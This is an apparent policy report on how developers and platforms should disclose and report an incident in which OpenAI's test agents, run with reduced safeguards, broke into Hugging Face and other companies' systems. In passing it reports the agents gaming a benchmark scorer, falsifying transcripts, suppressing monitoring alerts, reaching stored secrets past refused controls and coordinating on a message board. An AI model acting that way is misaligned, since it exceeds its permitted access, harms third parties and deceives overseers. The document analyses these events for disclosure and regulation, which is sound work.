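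Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could remove them from the test, but a model with the same habits might behave just as badly the next time it meets an impossible task. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them. OpenAI can train the next model differently, monitor its reasoning and restrict its internet access, but it cannot release a version that is known to be free of the fault.

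It is also harder to test whether a change has worked. JFrog's engineers can repeat an attack on the new version of Artifactory and check that it fails, but an agent may respond differently each time it receives the same task. A test of 100 runs would usually miss a fault that appears once in 1,000.

Models from different developers may have the same fault because developers use similar data and training methods. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that text designed to defeat the safety training of openly available models also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI entered outside systems during tests in 2026. Badly configured test environments partly explain this, but the July behaviour was probably not limited to OpenAI.

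A developer that finds such a fault should therefore tell other developers, much as Kaminsky told other vendors. How much it should withhold from the public depends on whether an attacker could use the information. If someone finds text that defeats a model's safety training, publishing the exact words lets anyone try them immediately. The July agents' habits are different because the most useful warning describes the conditions that brought them out: tasks with no known solution, a huge reasoning budget, and a shared service where agents could leave each other messages. Other developers could have checked their own tests for these conditions within a day.

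OpenAI described the message board at Black Hat on 5 August and published its figures on the unsolved tasks on 26 August, five weeks after its first statement. It may have told other developers privately before then. If it did not, they were running similar tests that summer without a warning that OpenAI could easily have sent.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

An outsider who finds a fault in an AI model often has no obvious place to report it, as *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes. Some researchers post their findings on social media, and some tell only one developer about a fault that affects several. Others stay quiet because they fear that the developer will close their accounts or sue them.

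Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report form that covers details such as the system's version, how to reproduce the fault, how often it occurs and whom it could harm. They want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and to promise not to punish researchers who follow reasonable rules. They also propose a central body that would pass each report to every developer, platform or other company that the fault may affect.

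A developer may reply that the reported behaviour is not a fault. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, 2024) suggests an independent panel to settle such disputes. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers tried a related process with 495 participants on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants earned money by showing that the model's documentation failed to mention or explain something about its behaviour, and representatives of the model's safety programme judged the claims. Changing the documentation warns people who are deciding whether to use the model, although it does not fix the model itself.

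These proposals mostly concern outsiders examining models that the public can use. In July, the main model was internal and OpenAI held nearly all the evidence, so no outside researcher could have reported it. The central body might still have helped Hugging Face in mid-July by asking every large developer to check its own runs for the signs that Hugging Face had found.

Such a body would hold a collection of working attacks, which criminals and governments would want to steal. With a broad definition of a flaw, it could also receive thousands of complaints about rude or wrong answers for every report of a serious fault. It would need staff to sort them, who could start with Longpre and colleagues' questions about harm and frequency.

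### The first public account

A company's first public statement should tell readers what happened and when, whom it may have affected, what they should do, what the company does not yet know, and when it will publish more. Hugging Face covered most of this on 16 July. It gave users advice and an address for questions, and said what it did not yet know. But it dated the intrusion only to "a weekend" and did not say when it would publish more.

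OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary and admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It published within a day of finding the link, which was more useful to other companies than a polished account a month later would have been. But it also used the post to recommend its programme for vetted defenders and discuss how capable its models had become. A company that has just harmed someone should not promote its products in the announcement. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, found the account "still very incomplete" and relayed a software engineer's remark that it read like marketing.

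Wording can also shift responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing an AI agent as acting on its own deflected some blame from the company, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University instead stressed how little human direction the agents had needed. Both descriptions are accurate, so a good account should explain what the agents did without instructions and which people chose the test, removed the safeguards and let the run continue.

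### Marking what is uncertain

Dubach uses four labels for claims about an incident. A claim is "confirmed" when named evidence supports it, and "assessed" when a named source interprets the evidence. It is "unknown" when investigators have not found the answer, and "corrected" when a later, dated statement has changed it.

OpenAI needed the second label in July, when it wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were intent on finding a solution to ExploitGym. It had known of their involvement for only a day. Later investigations showed that many agents already had the answers and were trying to get past the scorer. The first explanation was a sensible guess, but OpenAI could have written that it thought the agents were looking for solutions and that it had not yet read most of their transcripts.

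Reassuring statements need the same care. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and that its published software was clean. Nothing published since contradicts this. But agents had gained permission to change some of the company's private code. According to OpenAI's report, they modified one private repository, though the change never reached the live software. According to Dubach, the agents also opened a stored secret containing 136 keys, after Hugging Face's controls had refused 84 other operations on its stores of credentials and keys.

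A quick reader of the July statement might have concluded that the agents had changed nothing. Dubach recommends using separate sentences to say what an intruder could access, what it altered and what reached users. A company should also state the limits of its search, for example that it found no copying of the main database "in the logs we examined, which cover 9 to 13 July".

### Publishing together and naming others

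OpenAI titled its first account "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" and ended it with a friendly quotation from Delangue. JFrog then said the two companies had disclosed the incident jointly, but the account listed only OpenAI as its author. The title also gave little indication that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

On 28 July the companies tried a better arrangement. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline with contributions from OpenAI, and OpenAI updated its own statement. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's seven bullet points. Still, the affected company could describe the damage in its own words, and the developer could correct details it knew more about.

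A single joint report would save readers from reconciling two accounts, as The Record's reporters had to in July. But both companies' lawyers would have to approve it, and a small platform might accept wording it disagrees with to keep a large developer's goodwill. It makes more sense for the companies to agree on one timeline, publish it in both accounts and list the points on which they disagree.

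AI developers and hosting platforms also have to decide whether to name other organisations. The main reason to name one is that someone needs to act on the information. Companies using Artifactory had to install an update, so JFrog and OpenAI had to name the product once a fix was available. OpenAI was still withholding Organization 1's name in August. Organization 1's other customers have little need for it, since OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected them.

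Leaving a company unnamed may not keep it out of the news, as Modal found in July. The Stack ran the headline *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had shown Modal a draft and asked whether it wanted to be named, they could have made clear from the start that the agents had entered a customer's application rather than Modal's platform.

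### Correcting errors

Both companies changed their accounts as they learned more. Some changes added detail, while others replaced claims that had been wrong or easy to misread.

| Subject | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | OpenAI, 21 July: a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, 28 July: an internal research prototype, never intended for release |
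| What the agents wanted | OpenAI, 21 July: solutions to ExploitGym | OpenAI, 26 August: for many agents, a way past a check on how they had got the answer |
| The customer datasets | Hugging Face, late July: five datasets containing test solutions | Hugging Face, 30 July: five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the tests |
| The benchmark | Hugging Face, late July: wording that left the maintainers' role unclear | Hugging Face, 30 July: ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test |

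Hugging Face's correction about the benchmark protected the researchers who wrote ExploitGym from undeserved blame. OpenAI had run ExploitGym on its own machines, but readers could easily have blamed the researchers for the failure to contain the test. The correction also covered CyberGym, the other benchmark. The application that agents took over at Modal carried CyberGym's name, but according to Dubach, an unknown third party had set it up with an opening that the benchmark's own software does not have. Before publishing passages like these, a company should send them to the people they mention, who can spot such a mistake in minutes.

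Hugging Face also clarified that the activity it recovered spanned about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems. A customer checking its records for only the shorter period would have missed the preparations.

It is harder to judge how OpenAI changed its description of the unreleased model. OpenAI had first called it "pre-release", which suggested that the company was about to sell the model that had led the attack. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that the model was "never intended for public release" and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. It put this in a dated update above the original text, so readers could compare the two. But it presented the update as an explanation of the earlier term and did not admit that the term had been misleading.

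The new wording in July was accurate but narrow. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that regained control of Artifactory on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, its next major release. The July wording remains true because OpenAI described this model as distinct from Astra, with different later training, and because the agents running on it had attacked OpenAI, not Hugging Face. But customers waiting for Astra would probably have wanted to know in July that the two models were related.

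OpenAI also wrote on 28 July that it had deactivated the research prototype. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same model family, which was still in light use. The update it published that day covered its outside advisers but didn't mention the second version. Readers learned about it four weeks later from a sentence in the technical report. The discovery may not have made the earlier statement false, but it made it less reassuring, and OpenAI could have disclosed it with one line in the 29 July update.

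Outdated accounts also continue to circulate. Around the time Hugging Face published its timeline, Help Net Security reported on the Cloud Security Alliance's early review, which described a quiet day followed by a final day of intense activity. That does not match Hugging Face's daily counts, which peaked on 11 July. Hugging Face also appears never to have updated its 16 July post to name OpenAI, so someone who finds the post through a search may still think the attacker is unknown.

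A visible correction gives the date, the old claim, the new one and the reason for the change. The invented developer Calder AI might publish this one after comparing its transcript with Northgate's server records:

> **Correction, 9 March, 15:00 UTC.** On 5 March we wrote that our agents had copied the whole folder "survey-2025" from an account at Northgate Datasets. According to Northgate's records, its server sent 40 of the folder's 212 megabytes. We had relied on our agent's transcript, which recorded a complete download. We have told the account's owner and have left our original statement below.

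Dubach argues that reporting fails when a company changes its account silently, not when it makes changes like Hugging Face's. Companies may worry that each correction will produce another bad headline or help someone suing them. But if they wait until they are certain of everything, affected people hear nothing for weeks. If they edit quietly, anyone who saved the old page can accuse them of a cover-up.

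### What OpenAI left out

Complaints about missing details began within days. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI had a good excuse at that point, because it had known about its agents' role for only four days and was still finding flaws that other Artifactory customers had not repaired.

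That excuse was weaker by 26 August, when OpenAI published its 37-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had not included the prompt it gave the agents, any code, or the agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat. She found the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which contained lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. Wired made a similar complaint in the title of its article the same day, which is listed in ModernAction's *What We Still Don’t Know About OpenAI’s Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

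OpenAI's omission of the code is the easiest to defend. Hugging Face could safely publish some of its evidence because it runs its own service and had fixed the flaws for everyone at once. Artifactory also runs on customers' own machines, and some customers will have been slow to update, so publishing the code could have put them at risk. OpenAI described the flaws in enough detail for a specialist to follow, so it was not hiding how the intrusion had happened.

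The complaint about the agents' messages is only partly fair, because OpenAI included several of them, with extracts from the agents' reasoning, in the summary it published alongside the report. Anyone who read only the report would have missed them.

Forlini has a stronger case about the prompt. OpenAI had disclosed in July that models in the test are asked to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", but not whether the prompt included an instruction to leave outside systems alone. If it did, the agents disobeyed a clear order, and the problem lies mostly in how OpenAI trained them. If it did not, OpenAI sent agents with reduced safeguards to carry out attacks and relied on a faulty network to limit their targets. Publishing the prompt would carry little security risk, since ExploitGym comes with standard templates that developers can use or adapt. OpenAI did not answer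 Forlini's question about the prompt.

OpenAI also withheld the size of the agents' budgets, disclosing only that some were far larger than its products allow. A competitor might learn something from the exact numbers, but even a rough threshold would help other developers decide when to watch a test more closely, because OpenAI found that the agents using the most reasoning drove the incident. OpenAI's partners were already discussing the overall scale in public, and JFrog's August update put the whole chain of events at 3 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models), so giving a range for the budgets would have revealed little more.

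The most important thing OpenAI has not explained is why the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board that one of its teams had noticed in May. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the practices behind this, and the question was outside the scope METR and Redwood Research had agreed to. Security is a poor reason for withholding who received the warning in May and why it went no further, since an attacker could not use that information. An unfinished review is a better reason, but only if OpenAI commits to a date for publishing the result.

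## Reporting to authorities: which rules apply and when

A developer can leave an awkward question out of its public report, as OpenAI did with the warning one of its teams had in May. It has less choice when a law requires it to report to an authority. But an intrusion like July's does not clearly meet the conditions that trigger reporting under several of the laws that might apply.

AI laws put reporting duties on the developer, while general cybersecurity and data-protection laws mostly put them on the platform. The AI laws are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

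| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
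| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual report |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | National data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | Nothing automatically |
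| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud services | A "significant" incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National cyber response team or authority | The authority may inform the public |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Companies that the final rule covers, once it takes effect | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Anonymised summaries |
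| SEC rules (US listed companies) | The listed company | A "material" cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission | The whole filing, immediately |

### What the AI laws count as an incident

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

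The Code of Practice is more specific. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the text reproduced as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has this long to file its first report after learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
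- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law

A developer must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. The developer can report the root cause later, and should state what it does not yet know. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

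The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which does not cover general-purpose models, describes that duty as an early-warning system.

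California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

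The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Summaries of the law differ on which harms make an incident count as a loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions only death or bodily injury, which matches the statute.

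New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. It covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. July's intrusion might have met that test. But the governor negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk explains that these brought the Act closer to California's law. New York kept its 72-hour deadline (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), so developers will have to report faster under its law than under California's, but about a similarly narrow set of incidents.

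### A worked example

Suppose that in March 2027 a fictional developer, Calder AI, is testing an unreleased model. Its agents enter the production systems of Northgate Datasets, take 40 users' access tokens and copy some internal documents. Nobody is hurt. Both companies are private and have customers in the EU and the United States. Calder has signed the Code of Practice, and Northgate has 200 employees.

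| Rule | Must Calder report? | Must Northgate report? | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | Uncertain | No | "prior to their being placed on the market" (Act); "serious cybersecurity breach" (Code) |
| SB 53 | No, unless the model also deceived Calder | No | "death or bodily injury" |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reason | No | As in California |
| GDPR | Probably not | Probably | "unlikely to result in a risk" |
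| NIS2 | Probably not | Probably | "severe operational disruption" |
| CIRCIA | Probably not | Only if a final rule is in force and covers it | "covered entity" |
| SEC rules | No | No | "registrant", meaning a company that files with the SEC |

Northgate's clearest duty is under the GDPR. A token tied to a person's account is personal data, and a thief could use it to read that person's private files. Northgate might avoid reporting if it revoked all the tokens before anyone could use them and found no other personal data among the stolen documents, but it would still have to document the breach. Hugging Face was cautious after an earlier breach in which intruders may have obtained users' authentication secrets. It told data protection agencies as well as the police, according to *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024).

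NIS2 probably also applies, because Northgate stores customers' data online and is large enough, although it could dispute that it counts as a cloud provider. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if, for example, it could cost the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower, or if an intruder takes trade secrets. "Suspectedly malicious" access that could severely disrupt the service also counts. Northgate would not know on the first day that the intruder was an AI model trying to pass a test, so it would reasonably suspect malice. Calder's explanation a week later would not make the first warning a mistake.

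Calder is probably outside NIS2 because the incident disrupted Northgate's services, not its own. Whether it has duties under the GDPR is less certain, because it now holds copies of other people's data. A developer's duty is clearer when it was already responsible for protecting the data. For example, OpenAI's agents moved ChatGPT users' images to other sites. If any of those users were in Europe, OpenAI may have had to notify a data protection authority.

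In the United States, Calder and Northgate may well have no duty to report to anyone. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies have no duty under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, then missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The SEC's four-day cyber rule would apply to Northgate if it were listed and investors would consider the break-in important. The rule fits a developer poorly, even a listed one, because it concerns harm to the company's own systems or data. If Calder were listed, it might have to tell investors about a likely lawsuit, but not under that rule.

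SB 53 could apply if Calder's agents had also deceived Calder. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents deceived OpenAI in July when they falsified transcripts to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI would reply that this did not show a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The agents' suppression of OpenAI's monitoring alerts fits the law more closely, but it would still have to meet the catastrophic-risk condition.

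### Unreleased models and the AI Act

Whether Calder must report to the AI Office depends partly on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that July's intrusion probably fell outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and the model unreleased.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, done to gather data and check that the system complies. Calder planned no such test, even though agents that break into a real company are acting in the real world. A court could find that the escape was neither exempt research nor real-world testing,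 a case the Act does not provide for.

The July intrusion was easier to classify than Calder's because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe (European DIGITAL SME Alliance, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*). OpenAI had reduced Sol's safeguards for the test, but the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. Sol ran only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but that may be enough because the Act covers incidents to which a system contributes "directly or indirectly". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also considers the July intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

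Calder also has to decide whether the harm was serious. Stealing tokens is not obviously serious harm to property, though taking personal data may infringe a law that protects fundamental rights. The Code is clearer because it lists cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, and a company that has signed it will struggle to justify ignoring that provision. But the Code is only a way to comply with the Act, and it cannot extend the Act to models the Act exempts.

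I expect a careful lawyer would tell Calder to file within five days anyway. Filing a report takes little effort and is not an admission of wrongdoing, while a developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the laws miss

Legislators in California and New York designed their reporting thresholds for disasters. If an AI agent breaks into dozens of companies without hurting anyone or causing $1 billion in damage, the states might never receive a report. None of the publicly known incidents from 2026 clearly met California's threshold.

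SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use every three months, according to Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. California could therefore receive Calder's summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal model without receiving a report that the model had broken into Northgate.

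European reporting rules are weakest for unreleased models. Küsters calls this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts it with aviation, where investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

The AI Act and the two state laws do not require Calder to tell Northgate, and they would not have made OpenAI tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner. California lets officials share a report with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the California Legislature. Northgate therefore could not obtain Calder's report through a public-records request.

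An affected platform also has trouble making a formal complaint in the EU. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's general complaints tool, which does not cover complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A second channel does, but it is open only to companies that build AI systems on the provider's model. Northgate could use it only if it had built such a system on Calder's model. Otherwise it could write to the AI Office, but it would lack the formal right of complaint held by Calder's business customers.

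If both companies report, their reports go to different authorities. Northgate writes to a data protection authority and a national cyber response team about an unknown intruder, while Calder writes to the AI Office about its own model. The AI Act does not require these authorities to compare the reports. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI had to find the connection themselves. Hugging Face had told the police about an AI agent of unknown origin by the 16th, and OpenAI told the European Commission about its own agents several days later.

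Authorities could link reports of the same incident fairly easily if they put the same few fields on every form: times in UTC, network addresses, account names and the first characters of stolen credentials. A shared system could search for matches and alert both authorities. They would need rules to keep police evidence and personal data separate, but a matching network address and time would often be enough reason for them to contact each other.

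### What regulators did with reports in 2026

The European Commission heard about the July intrusion quickly. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public a day after finding the link to Hugging Face, so it must have briefed the Commission well within the Code's five-day limit. It is not known whether that briefing contained everything a first report should.

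OpenAI did not report every incident. In May, its agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* of 18 September. Independent researchers had revealed the incident a week earlier. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

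News outlets disagree about which incidents OpenAI reported. On 7 September, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when it arrived. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) linked this report to the German wiki that agents had used as a message board. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki. Euractiv is probably right, because it distinguishes the two cases and Regnier's quoted remarks do not identify the incident. The Commission could prevent this confusion by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with only the date and kind of incident.

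The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data, so that figure is not a count of developers questioned about safety.

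The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. According to Euronews' account, which Constantin (2026) relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without independently verifying it, both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said publicly that the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

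A request for information does not mean that the Commission has found a violation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model and then ask the developer to correct the problem. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more orders of this kind than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

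Martino Lena (2026) warns in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that even with full access, the Office would judge developers largely by their own definitions. A developer decides what counts as safe and when it has tested enough, and does not have to acknowledge or explain these choices. Lena proposes a public list of such choices that every developer would have to fill in. For incident reports, the list could include the developer's threshold for calling an incident serious, which would have shown in advance whether OpenAI thought incidents like those involving the wiki and RubyGems needed reporting. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

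None of the reports that developers filed about the year's incidents appears to be public. The public also doesn't know whether OpenAI filed anything under SB 53 or what happened to Hugging Face's police report. In July, The Record asked whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint once it knew who was responsible. The public has learned much more from lawsuits, Australia's parliament and the companies' own accounts than from any of the reporting systems in the table.

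### How early to require a report

An early report is most valuable when the intruder is still active or other organisations are at risk. If a platform reports within 24 hours, an authority can warn other platforms and ask large developers to check their tests, but if the platform waits until after a full investigation, the authority can do little except study what went wrong.

Early reports are also often incomplete or wrong, as the two companies' first public accounts were in July. An authority that treated either account as final would have looked for an outside criminal or misunderstood the agents' motive. This is a good reason to require little information in the first report, but it doesn't justify delaying that report, because both companies already had network records that another organisation could have used.

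Regnier said the AI Act requires reports to be "precise and faithful" about the measures a company proposes. That is reasonable for a final report, but a company that fears punishment for an honest mistake in its first report will have lawyers rewrite it until the deadline. Authorities should punish statements a company knows to be false and accept corrections without penalty.

Duplicate forms are a more practical problem. In the example, Northgate would have to send an early warning within a day, two separate notices within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that, while also replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. A large developer has staff for this work, but a platform with 200 employees may need the same few people to fill in the forms and make the repairs.

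Governments have started to reduce the overlap. New York's new office can accept federal reporting rules as an alternative to its own, according to Davis Polk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws. It also proposed extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. These changes would help platforms, but authorities would learn of fewer incidents, and later. The proposed entry point did not include the AI Act's reports on general-purpose models, where developers and platforms most need to coordinate their reporting.

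Legislators could require a developer to send a one-page notice within 72 hours of learning that its model has entered someone else's system without permission. The duty would apply even if the developer had not released the model and no one was hurt. The developer would also have to send the affected organisation a copy. A full report, with the root cause if known, could follow after 30 days. One form could serve every authority that needs it.

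A low threshold would produce many reports, and a small office could easily miss a serious one among the minor ones. The Code already lets developers combine similar incidents that occur close together, and the same rule could apply to the one-page notice. A developer whose agents reused leaked tokens at 20 websites in one week would then file one notice listing all 20.

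## Standing arrangements for sharing: bilateral agreements and industry bodies

A developer and a platform can agree now to send each other a one-page notice of an incident, rather than wait for legislators to require one, which may take years. They can also agree on whom to call and what each will do in the first few hours. An industry body can extend similar agreements to companies that have never dealt with each other.

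### An agreement between two companies

Calder AI and Northgate Datasets, the invented developer and platform, might begin by ranking incidents.

| Level | What has happened | First notice | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calder's agents may still be inside Northgate's systems, or may hold a credential that still works | Phone call within an hour of the first reasonable suspicion | Every four hours |
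| 2 | The agents got in, but their access has ended | Phone call within 24 hours | Daily |
| 3 | The agents tried and failed, or left spam | Monthly list | None unless Northgate asks |

Staff who are unsure should choose the more urgent level. The clock starts at suspicion because a developer that waits for proof can wait a long time, as OpenAI did before it emailed Services Australia. The rest of the agreement could be short:

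Under their agreement, Northgate and Calder will each keep a phone number that is answered at any hour by someone who can stop a test or close an account, and each will ring the other's number once a month without warning. If Northgate finds an intruder it cannot identify, it may send Calder a list of addresses, hostnames, account names and file hashes. Calder will search its records, including those of internal tests, and reply within 12 hours even if it finds nothing. After a level 1 or 2 notice, both companies will keep their logs and transcripts for a year, and Calder will also keep a copy of the model that it can run. Either company may give technical indicators to anyone who needs them to stop an intrusion, but it will ask before passing on other material and will not train models on that material. Either company may publish its own account, but it will show the other a draft 24 hours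 earlier and correct factual errors. Neither may block publication. Calder will hold its testing contractors to these terms. The companies will hold two joint exercises a year, at least one outside working hours.

Clause 2 would probably have helped most in July, because a search request works when only the platform knows about the intrusion. The notice times would not have helped until OpenAI suspected its own agents.

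The owner of a hobby wiki will never negotiate terms like these, but a developer could publish the first five clauses as a standing promise to anyone whose systems its agents enter. The promise would require little of the developer in a year with few incidents, and journalists and courts could hold the developer to it when serious incidents occur.

### Practising before an incident

In a useful exercise, an organiser plants the same invented hostname in copies of Northgate's server logs and Calder's test records on a Saturday night. Northgate's staff know only that they have an intruder. The organiser times how long Northgate takes to reach someone at Calder, and how long Calder takes to find the match and stop the run. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took more than five hours from an alert to the first shutdowns, so even a practised team may find a few weak steps. The organiser could also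 plant a false lead, such as a leaked password that two unrelated intruders have used, to see whether anyone blames Calder too soon.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has run similar exercises. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two, in which companies, federal agencies and international partners talked through invented incidents without touching real systems. CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which includes checklists for companies reporting an incident. The checklists cover what happened, how the company noticed, which systems and models were involved and what the company has done in response.

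Calder and Northgate could save some drafting by adopting that checklist. But CISA wrote it mainly for attacks on AI systems, such as someone stealing or corrupting a model. In July the AI system was the intruder, so the companies would have to add details of the agent's task and safeguards. The playbook is also voluntary and sets no deadlines for sharing between companies.

Even a good bilateral agreement is hard to repeat across many companies. If each of ten developers signed one with each of 50 platforms, they would need 500 agreements and 500 sets of exercises. A single industry body could connect the same companies with 60 memberships.

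### How an ISAC works

An ISAC (information sharing and analysis centre) is a membership organisation through which companies in one industry exchange security information. In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set them up, and banks have used one, FS-ISAC, since 1999. It now has roughly 5,000 member firms around the world, and larger firms pay higher fees.

A bank that notices a new attack sends FS-ISAC a report, under its own name or anonymously. Analysts check it, compare it with other reports and remove details that would identify the bank. They then send members an alert with the indicators and advice on how to respond, labelled to show how widely members may share it. A bank can therefore warn its competitors about an attack without telling them it was the victim.

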